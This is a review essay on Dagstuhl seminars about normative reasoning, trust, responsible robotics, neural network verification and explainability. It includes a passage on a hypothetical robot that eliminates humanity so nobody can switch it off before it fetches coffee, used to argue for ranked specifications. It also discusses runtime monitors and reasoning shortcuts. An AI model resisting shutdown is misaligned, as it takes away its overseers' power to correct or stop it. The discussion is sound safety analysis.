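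Seminar 23151, "Normative Reasoning for AI", returned to these problems from 10 to 14 April 2023. Its organisers were Agata Ciabattoni of TU Wien, John Horty, Slavkovik and van der Torre. Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues report in *Normative Reasoning for AI* that one group looked at agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Engineers can have a theorem prover tell the agent which actions comply with the norms, but this takes a lot of computation and copes badly with raw sensor data. They can instead penalise violations during training, which is efficient, but the result is opaque and nobody knew how to extend the method to complicated sets of norms. The participants all wanted to combine the two methods and expected integrating them to be the hardest part.

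Dennis, by then at the University of Manchester, supplied a realistic test case, the UK Highway Code, which she and her colleagues had formalised. The Code separates what drivers legally "must" do from what they "should" do. It also contains rules such as "be considerate to other road users", which a programmer can apply only by bringing in norms that aren't in the Code.

Another group described what can happen when a company's AI service violates a norm and the company responds by making that violation impossible. The constrained service then violates a different norm, and the company adds another constraint. After enough rounds, the service's behaviour is neither desirable nor predictable. Making violations impossible is called regimentation, which the NorMAS researchers had discussed in 2007. The group wanted designers to give machines norms to reason with, and values for deciding between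 norms that conflict.

The seminar met four months after ChatGPT's release. Jan Broersen of Utrecht University argued that models like ChatGPT can answer ethical questions but do not base their own behaviour on what they know, and that existing guardrails did little to close this gap. His argument was plausible in 2023, but Anthropic's 2026 experiments with training models to give moral advice suggest that developers can close the gap at least in part.

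### Misplaced trust, from robots to chatbots

People can also trust a machine too much. In 2019 a group that included Malle and AJung Moon, of the Open Roboethics Institute in Vancouver, studied the difference between what people think a robot can do and what it actually can. For example, a person who looks at the object you are describing is usually following what you say, but a robot can point its cameras at the object without understanding a word.

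The group blamed exaggerated media reports and advertising, but also researchers. In "Wizard of Oz" experiments, a hidden person controls the robot, and participants may leave believing that the robot acted on its own. A cause that is harder to remove is the assumption that a robot with a sophisticated ability must also have the basic ones, which people make because humans learn simple skills before difficult ones. The same assumption misleads chatbot users, since a chatbot can write a competent legal brief but miscount the items in a list.

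Fisher and colleagues report that the group did not know how people recover from such misjudgements. The group called for studies that follow the same people over time, and suggested that robots explain their limits during use. Kerstin Fischer of the University of Southern Denmark pointed out that a robot without social signals is tiresome to use, but that adding them encourages people to overestimate what it can do.

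A separate group worked on repairing trust after a failure and began sorting failures by type. This led to a taxonomy of failures and remedies, one of the seminar's more tangible results, which was published at the main human-robot interaction conference in 2020. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Ethics and Trust* lists it among four publications linked to the seminar. Malle's group turned its discussion into a book chapter, and Dennis co-wrote a short paper on ethical reasoning in defeasible logic, which allows rules to have exceptions.

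Seminar 21381 applied the same concerns to chatbots and voice assistants in September 2021, fourteen months before the release of ChatGPT. The organisers were Effie Lai-Chong Law of Durham University, Asbjørn Følstad of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, Jonathan Grudin of Microsoft and Björn Schuller of the University of Augsburg. Most participants joined online because of the pandemic. According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Conversational Agent as Trustworthy Autonomous System (Trust-CA)*, Grudin listed ten kinds of trust that a user might place in such an agent. One group described trust as a cycle of building, maintaining and repairing, and another drafted an eight-provision code of ethics. The organisers called it "grossly unethical" to persuade people to trust an agent that does not deserve it, but they also considered it harmful for people to reject one that would have helped them.

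By June 2026 a different community had taken up the subject. Lucie Flek of the University of Bonn, Jennifer Hu of Johns Hopkins University, Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University and Tomer Ullman of Harvard University organised seminar 26241, on social intelligence in AI. The guest list in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Social Intelligence in AI Systems* consists largely of language technology researchers and cognitive scientists, and includes none of the 2019 participants.

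The 2026 participants warned against mistaking fluent conversation for social reasoning, according to the Lamarr Institute, where Flek also works. They found that existing benchmarks measure only part of social intelligence and asked for long-term studies of how AI affects users' trust, learning, autonomy and wellbeing. Malle's group had asked for similar studies seven years earlier. The 2026 participants also discussed when an AI system should resist its user instead of complying, and they are preparing a position paper.

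### A roadmap for responsible robotics

The robotics side of the 2019 seminar led to a third meeting, Seminar 23371, "Roadmap for Responsible Robotics", which ran from 10 to 15 September 2023. Fisher, now at Manchester, and Slavkovik organised it with Anna Dobrosovestnova of TU Wien and Nick Schuster of the Australian National University. Eight of the 31 participants had also attended in 2019.

In *Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, Fisher, Slavkovik and colleagues distinguish six senses of responsibility: role, professional, moral, legal, social and environmental. If a technician skips a brake check and the delivery robot then knocks down a pedestrian, the technician has failed in a role responsibility, the operator may be legally liable, and the designers may be morally at fault for not foreseeing the accident.

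The participants also settled on eight values through repeated voting: dignity, autonomy, privacy, safety, trust, justice or fairness, accountability and sustainability. They defined trust as people having good reason to believe that robots are aligned with their legitimate interests. This is close to the kind of trust that Matthias thought no certificate could secure.

Helen Beebee, a philosopher at the University of Leeds, objected to the list. She argued that fairness is only one way of behaving well and that robots, which act in local situations, need the others just as much. Members of the working group on fairness had similar doubts.

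Michael Milford of Queensland University of Technology made the most concrete contribution, on robots that can detect when their own estimates are unreliable. He compared two systems for locating a vehicle. The first is right 99 per cent of the time but detects none of its errors, so the vehicle relies on a wrong position 1 per cent of the time. The second is right only 95 per cent of the time but detects 95 per cent of its errors, so undetected errors occur only 0.25 per cent of the time (5 per cent of 5 per cent). Milford added that the first system would be much easier to publish in a leading venue.

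The less accurate system is safer only if the vehicle can respond sensibly to a warning, such as by stopping or handing over to a person. It also gives a warning nearly 5 per cent of the time. Milford expected many robots to work alongside people because of such problems with capability and operation. His view counts against the 2019 organisers' claim that ethics and trust were the main obstacles.

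All 31 participants signed the finished roadmap, which came out in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Magazine* in December 2025. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) recommends that universities teach future engineers about ethics, safety standards and misuse. Companies should assess risks, train users and be open about what their products cannot do. Governments should regulate, keep the rules up to date and inform the public. These recommendations had hardly changed since the 2023 report, and they are general enough that many companies could claim to follow them already.

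The new material is more specific. The authors now treat dignity, autonomy, privacy and safety as rights to respect, and the other four values as goods to promote. From these they derive three requirements: transparency, understandability and predictability. They divide a robot's life into five phases, from design to maintenance, and ask who is accountable in each. Before deployment, they want an independent organisation to carry out at least seven checks:

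- looking at the robot and listening to it, both switched off and running
- practical tests under normal and abnormal conditions
- comparing measurements with the specified limits
- reviewing the circuit and layout diagrams
- reviewing the software
- reviewing the risk assessment
- reviewing the documents

None of the seven checks requires a formal proof. That is surprising in a project led by Fisher, a verification researcher who told the 2023 seminar that critical robots need verification stronger than probabilistic estimates. The checks resemble a thorough industrial inspection, which most manufacturers could carry out now, whereas formal proofs are not yet feasible for most complete robots.

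The section on privacy is also new. The authors cite a robot vacuum cleaner that filmed a person in the bathroom. People at the robot company then spread the footage on social media. On safety, the authors connect robotics with the debate about artificial general intelligence and the loss of human control over it, which the 2023 report did not mention. They argue that both fields want systems to act predictably and in line with human values. In their revised version of Milford's example, the second system is right 90 per cent of the time and detects 99 per cent of its failures, which cuts undetected errors to 0.1 per cent but roughly doubles the alarms.

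The largest addition is a list of 28 gaps and open questions. The authors name who should fill the 20 more pressing gaps, and give a rough time frame for the 12 most urgent. A selection shows the range:

| Gap | Who should fill it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of progress in responsible robotics | Social scientists, standards committees | Short term |
| Making explainability and predictability usable in engineering | Engineers, philosophers | Short term |
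| Reporting irresponsible incidents and practices | Legislators, regulators, the profession | Medium term |
| Testbeds for ethical harms | Researchers, users | Medium term |
| Settling trade-offs between values | Policy experts, regulators | Long term |
| Clear requirements and tools for design and verification | Engineers | Less urgent, no date |

The first row is a candid admission that indicators are missing, and without them nobody can tell whether the roadmap is working. The fifth is again the problem of conflicting norms, which the roadmap now predicts will take longest. On the 2019 dispute over moral agency, the roadmap says that responsible robotics is about human responsibility, not the machine's, and leaves the moral agency of robots among the open questions.

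Araiza-Illan and colleagues acknowledge that most of them come from the Global North and from research in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The organisers had said much the same in 2023 and promised to include more diverse perspectives in future versions, but the paper's 31 authors are the people who attended the seminar. Two of them worked for companies, Johnson & Johnson and PAL Robotics. They also say they do not cover the legal side. This matters more than they suggest, because legal responsibility is one of their six senses of responsibility and several of the gaps are for legislators and regulators to fill.

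## Verifying and explaining systems that learn, 2017 to 2026

Dennis's 2019 proofs relied on explicit ethical rules, which a neural network does not have. Training sets the network's weights, and engineers then have to find out what the resulting system does. Since 2017, participants in a separate series of Dagstuhl seminars have discussed whether formal verification can help engineers do this.

| Seminar | Dates | Organisers | Problem it set itself |
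|---|---|---|---|
| 17351 | 27 August–1 September 2017 | Susmit Jha, Andreas Krause, Sanjit Seshia, Xiaojin Zhu | Bringing together two fields that rarely met |
| 18121 | 18–23 March 2018 | Nils Jansen, Joost-Pieter Katoen, Pushmeet Kohli, Jan Kretinsky | What a guarantee means for a system without a well-defined model |
| 22291 | 17–22 July 2022 | Sébastien Bardin, Vijay Ganesh, Somesh Jha | Getting proofs to work on much larger networks |
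| 24361 | 1–6 September 2024 | Jansen, Mykel Kochenderfer, Kretinsky, Jana Tumova | Making real robots reliable |
| 25061 | 2–7 February 2025 | Vaishak Belle, Michael Benedikt, Dana Drachsler-Cohen, Daniel Neider | Using logic to check, constrain, train and explain networks |

The first meeting largely served to introduce machine learning and formal methods researchers to each other. The former generalise from examples, while the latter deduce consequences from exact models. The organisers scheduled tutorials to give them a common vocabulary. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning and Formal Methods* mentions one direct result, a research project that a participant started afterwards.

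By 2018 the questions were more specific. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning and Model Checking Join Forces* discusses what verification means when nobody has a well-defined model of the system and the system may change. The participants listed eight great challenges, the first of which was the safety verification of deep neural networks. Kohli worked at Google DeepMind, so this series had the machine learning expertise that the 2016 seminar on moral machines had lacked.

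### A proof about a small network

Researchers first tried to verify neural networks in the early 2000s, mostly for use in aircraft, according to Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Verification of Neural Networks*. Interest revived after 2014, when other researchers showed that a tiny change to an image could make an accurate network misclassify it. *Robustness* is the property that rules this out. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define it for a network *f* and an input *x̂*. The network is robust around *x̂* if, for every input *x*,

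‖*x̂* − *x*‖ ≤ ε implies ‖*f*(*x̂*) − *f*(*x*)‖ ≤ δ.

In words, changing the input by at most ε changes the output by at most δ. If the network makes a yes-or-no decision, it is enough to show that the decision stays the same.

Suppose a car brakes whenever the output *y* of a very small network is positive. The network has two sensor readings as inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, and two hidden units. Each unit applies the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

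- *h₁* = ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*)
- *h₂* = ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂*)
- *y* = 2*h₁* − *h₂*

With readings of *x₁* = 1 and *x₂* = 0, both hidden units equal 1, so *y* = 1 and the car brakes. But each sensor may be off by up to 0.1.

Interval arithmetic covers every combination of readings at once. *x₁* lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and *x₂* between −0.1 and 0.1, so both hidden units lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The lowest possible output is 2 × 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.4 and the highest is 2 × 1.2 − 0.8 = 1.6. The whole interval is positive, which proves that the car always brakes.

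If the sensors may be off by 0.2, the hidden units lie between 0.6 and 1.4, and the same calculation puts *y* between −0.2 and 2.2. This result is inconclusive because the interval includes negative numbers that the network may never produce. Both hidden units stay positive, so the formula simplifies to *y* = *x₁* − 3*x₂*, which ranges from 0.2 to 1.8 and is therefore never negative. The interval method gave too low a minimum because it combined the lowest *h₁* with the highest *h₂*, which can't occur together. The lowest *h₁* requires *x₁* to be 0.8, while the highest *h₂* requires it to be 1.2.

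Such a method is *sound but incomplete*, meaning that whatever it proves is true, but it fails to prove some true statements. Here it proves that the car brakes for errors up to about 0.17, although the car actually brakes for any error below 0.25. With an error of 0.3 the car can fail to brake, since readings of 0.7 and 0.3 give *y* = −0.2.

*Exact* methods avoid false alarms by splitting the problem into cases. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once a program has fixed which of the two each unit does, the network is a linear formula whose exact minimum is easy to find. Two units give at most four cases, and only one of them can occur in the example. But each further undecided unit can double the number of cases, so 30 units may give more than a billion. Practical tools therefore use quickly computed bounds to settle as many units as they can, and split cases only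 for the rest.

### How large a network can be

According to Schloss Dagstuhl's *Machine Learning and Logical Reasoning*, in 2022 the best-known exact solver, Reluplex, and its successors could handle networks of at most a few thousand nodes. The seminar's organisers wanted to reach millions. Newer tools such as α,β-CROWN, which combines better bounds with case splitting, can prove robustness for some image classifiers with millions of parameters. But in *Logic and Neural Networks*, the report on the 2025 seminar, Belle, Benedikt and colleagues still say that existing methods do not scale to the very deep networks common in practice. Frontier language models are several orders of magnitude larger again.

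A single size limit would be misleading because the difficulty of verifying a network depends on how many of its units remain undecided. A large network with a tiny permitted change can be easier to verify than a small one with a big change.

Robots with cameras are harder to verify because each image supplies too many inputs for standard tools to handle. In *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy* (Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues), an eleven-member working group proposes a way around this. Engineers would first train an encoder that reduces each image to a few numbers relevant to control, such as the distance to an obstacle, and discards lighting and texture. They would use conformal prediction, a statistical technique, to measure how reliably the encoder ignores them. Then they would learn a simpler model of how the robot behaves over time in terms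 of those numbers, and verify it with established tools. The plan is plausible, but the proof would apply to a learned approximation of the robot, and the statistical estimate of accuracy would cover only part of that approximation.

Even an ordinary proof can fail to apply to the deployed network, because verifiers often assume exact real numbers while the computer running the network rounds them. Cordeiro and colleagues report discrepancies between the exact and rounded versions. The 2017 participants had already discussed this problem in a joint session with a concurrent seminar on floating-point programs.

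### Deciding what to prove

Even a faster verifier would need a property to verify. The oldest benchmark in the field is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Its network takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, and recommends one of five actions. The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it. One is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Because every input has a physical meaning, the engineers could state this property exactly.

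Pixels have no such meaning on their own, and nobody has a formula for which arrangements of them show a pedestrian. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is usually no mathematical definition of the inputs a network will receive in use, either. Researchers instead check a small region around each training example. The resulting proof covers slightly altered versions of the training photographs, but not a street that looks different from all of them.

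The main objection to verification as a route to safe AI is that most of what people want from a safe or ethical machine is hard to define formally. Robustness attracts so much work partly because it can be defined in one line. To prove that a chatbot never helps a poisoner, a developer would have to define every request that amounts to asking for such help and every answer that provides it, which would be harder to get right than the network itself.

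Verification specialists largely accept the objection. At the 2024 seminar, Sydney Katz of Stanford University and her colleagues presented it as an open problem, arguing that specifying properties for large networks is as important as scaling up the tools. The verification group at the 2025 seminar went further, concluding that the field focuses too much on a few properties whose practical value may not justify the effort.

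Two speakers with industrial applications in mind reached similar views. Julien Girard-Satabin described seven years of applying the French Atomic Energy Commission's verification tools in industry. He said that a learned system's intended behaviour is implicit in things like its dataset and training objective, which nobody can formalise. Pierre-Jean Meyer of Gustave Eiffel University spoke about railways, where certification has long relied on formal methods. He said that current approaches do not carry over to AI components in autonomous trains, mainly because they require too much computation and formal specifications are difficult to write.

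Katz's group has tried a partial remedy for images, using a generative model to help specify properties. If the model can turn a vehicle's position into a realistic camera image, engineers can state the property in terms of positions and check the network on the corresponding images. The proof then depends on how realistic the generated images are. The 2025 group also suggested synthesising properties automatically, though someone would have to judge whether they were worth having.

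In 2024 Kretinsky led a group on another problem: people leave their most important requirements unstated. His example, familiar from AI safety, is a robot that is told to fetch coffee and eliminates the human race so that nobody can switch it off before it finishes. Being able to switch the robot off was an unstated requirement with a higher priority than the coffee. The group wanted to arrange specifications in an explicit hierarchy and asked what the ranking should mean. Under a strict ordering, the robot never reduces its owner's ability to switch it off, however much coffee is at stake. If trade-offs are allowed, it will give up some of that ability for enough coffee.

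The verification researchers also asked who should supply each level. The robot could learn some preferences from its user, engineers could hard-code others, and a certification authority could check a legally binding set. A hardware off switch might make the rest of the problem easier. These questions are close to the problem of conflicting norms studied at the 2019 and 2023 seminars, but the hierarchy was still a proposal, and its basic meaning was undecided.

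### Building constraints into training

If engineers can write a requirement down, they may not need to wait until after training to check it. *Logic and Neural Networks*, Schloss Dagstuhl's announcement of the 2025 seminar, calls enforcing such requirements a crucial aspect of AI safety. There are two main methods. One adds a penalty to the *loss function*, the score that training is meant to reduce, whenever the network breaks a rule. The other adds a layer that corrects the output so that it cannot break the rule. The NorMAS researchers discussed a similar choice in 2007, between punishing violations and preventing them.

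If a robot arm has a speed limit of one metre per second, penalising higher speeds during training makes them rare but doesn't rule them out, because training balances the penalty against everything else in the score. Adding a final layer that replaces any higher speed with exactly one metre per second guarantees that the network's output stays within the limit. Mihaela Stoian of the University of Oxford presented similar layers that enforce more complicated rules in networks that generate synthetic data tables. Her method made the data more useful for training other models without making generation much slower.

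A speed limit is easy to enforce because it concerns only a number that the network outputs. The rule "stop for people" also requires the network to recognise a person. Emile van Krieken of the University of Edinburgh warned that such rules are open to *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a network can satisfy a rule perfectly in training without learning the concepts in it.

Suppose a car must stop if it sees a red light or a pedestrian, and its developers train it only on whether it should have stopped. A network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light will still stop whenever it should, because the rule requires stopping for both. If an ambulance service then adds an exception that lets the car pass red lights in an emergency, the car will drive at pedestrians during emergencies. A verifier that checked only the original rule would have approved the network. Sara Magliacane of the University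 of Amsterdam had raised the same danger at the 2024 seminar, and proposed learning the concepts separately, with a small number of labelled examples for each, before applying any rules to them.

### Systems that change after deployment

All the methods described so far assume that somebody knows the requirements before the system goes into use. Seminar 26051, "User-Aligned Assessment of AI Systems" (25 to 30 January 2026), dropped this assumption. Its organisers were YooJung Choi and Siddharth Srivastava of Arizona State University, Hazem Torfah of Chalmers University of Technology, and Georgios Fainekos, who had attended the 2024 seminar from Toyota.

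A household robot may receive software updates, learn from experience and get new instructions from its owner every day, so a certificate issued at the factory may soon no longer apply. Schloss Dagstuhl's *User-Aligned Assessment of AI Systems* considers how non-experts could state their own goals and safety requirements, and how a system could be checked against them on the spot in a new environment. Torfah had described part of the answer in 2024: *runtime verification*, which checks what a system is doing while it runs instead of trying to cover everything it might do. A monitor could, for example, stop the robot at the nursery door while the baby is asleep, even if an update has changed how the robot plans its route.

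This is a reasonable but partial reply to the objection about specification. Owners know things about their homes that no engineer could have written down in advance, but they can forget to mention the off switch as easily as an engineer can, and the organisers list badly specified objectives among the pitfalls. A monitor also has to notice a violation early enough to prevent it, which is easier at a nursery door than in a conversation.

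Eric Bodden and Axel-Cyrille Ngonga Ngomo of Paderborn University, Christian Kästner of Carnegie Mellon University and Julia Rubin of the University of British Columbia organised the September 2026 seminar on "Resilient AI-Driven Software Systems" (26372). Schloss Dagstuhl's *Resilient AI-Driven Software Systems* defines resilience as the ability to maintain or restore an acceptable level of service after unexpected events, changes in the environment or attacks. This is a lower but useful standard compared with robustness, which requires a network to keep its decision when the input changes slightly. A resilient system may get the decision wrong, provided that the software around it detects the error and recovers.

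The organisers wanted a shared definition, benchmarks for cases such as AI-written code and self-driving perception, and a blueprint for development. They describe the combination of machine learning and software engineering as new, although Schloss Dagstuhl reports that an earlier seminar there on autonomous systems had already started from the view that better learning algorithms alone cannot assure safety. Deciding which level of service is acceptable, which is also a specification, remains hard.

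### What counts as a good explanation

When nobody can prove that a system is safe, an explanation might still help people notice when it is wrong. Dagstuhl has hosted several meetings on explanation, including one in 2019 on explainable cyber-physical systems, such as cars and robots (19023), and two on interactive visualisation and trust (20382 and 22351). The verification seminars also discussed explanation, but did not agree on terms. The 2022 organisers called a model explainable if people can discern a causal relationship between its inputs and outputs, and interpretable if it comes with mathematical guarantees about its errors. In 2024 Karinne Ramirez Amaro of Chalmers used "interpretable" for methods that examine a model's structure, and "explainable" for methods that give reasons for a decision without requiring anyone to understand the model.

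Seminar 25142, from 30 March to 2 April 2025, tried to make explanations testable. Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow, Stefano Teso of the University of Trento and Elizabeth Daly of IBM Research organised it. In *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth reports finding nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations across 160 publications. Stumpf complained that many studies never test their explanations on people.

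The participants concentrated on a few criteria. *Fidelity* is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its decision, and *stability* is whether similar inputs get similar explanations. They wanted researchers to check both before involving users. They distinguished *perceived* from *actual* understanding, because people who wrongly think they understand a system may rely on it too much. They also distinguished trust, an attitude, from reliance, which an experimenter can observe.

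The usual test of fidelity is to change whatever the explanation identifies as important and see whether the output changes. Even in the braking network, which has only two inputs, the result depends on how the inputs are changed. Setting *x₁* to zero changes the output from 1 to 0, while *x₂* is already zero, so by this test only *x₁* matters. But raising *x₁* by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the output, and raising *x₂* by 0.1 subtracts 0.3, so by that test *x₂* matters three times as much. Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Stumpf and colleagues accept that the right test of fidelity depends on the task and the kind of explanation.

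Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI questioned whether an explanation has to describe the model's workings. He treats an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, even if the model reached that conclusion another way. His group has a language model write out such an argument, then asks the model whether each fact is true and each step valid. This is enough for a user who wants to know whether an answer is right, but not for someone auditing a recruitment system for sex discrimination, because a biased system can produce a valid argument for rejecting a woman. The seminar's advice on auditing puts fidelity and stability among the most important criteria, which seems right.

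### Three designs for testing explanations

The participants then split into groups and designed three experiments for others to use. One tests whether explanations help experts improve a model that classifies tumours into five types. Each expert sees 20 images, and the designers recommend that the model get three of them wrong, since more mistakes might destroy the experts' trust. A control group corrects the model without explanations. The researchers retrain the model on the corrections and measure whether it has improved. The designers could not decide whether to tell experts the model's true accuracy or a fixed figure such as 95 per cent, which would be misleading for a set of images on which the model is right 85 per cent of the time.

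The second design is about fairness in a system that screens job applicants. Applicants, hiring managers, watchdogs and job centre staff would each look at different versions of the interface and fill in a questionnaire. Online volunteers could play the applicants, though the group doubted they could convincingly play hiring managers. This is the weakest of the three designs because it depends heavily on whether people think the system is fair, and an explanation can be reassuring without being true. The group did include measures of fidelity and actual understanding, which would catch some such explanations.

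The third design is the most convincing. A nurse has one free intensive care bed and must choose among ten patients, first alone and then after seeing an AI system's ranking. One group of nurses sees only the ranking. A second also sees which changes to the patients' data would have reversed it, and a third sees how much each piece of data contributed. The system's advice is correct in 80 per cent of cases. Researchers count how often nurses follow correct advice, reject correct advice and follow wrong advice.

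If nurses on their own choose correctly 70 per cent of the time, an explanation that simply persuades them to obey the system will raise their score to the system's 80 per cent, even though they now follow every wrong recommendation. A good explanation would make them follow the system more often when it is right and less often when it is wrong. Because this experiment counts the two cases separately, it could distinguish between these effects.

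*Bridging the Gap in XAI* (2025) argues that current evaluations are subjective and open to manipulation, and that without reliable measures it will be difficult to ensure that explainable systems comply with the law. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas describes a survey of explainability researchers in universities and industry, who were somewhat optimistic about their tools but had no way to quantify the benefits.
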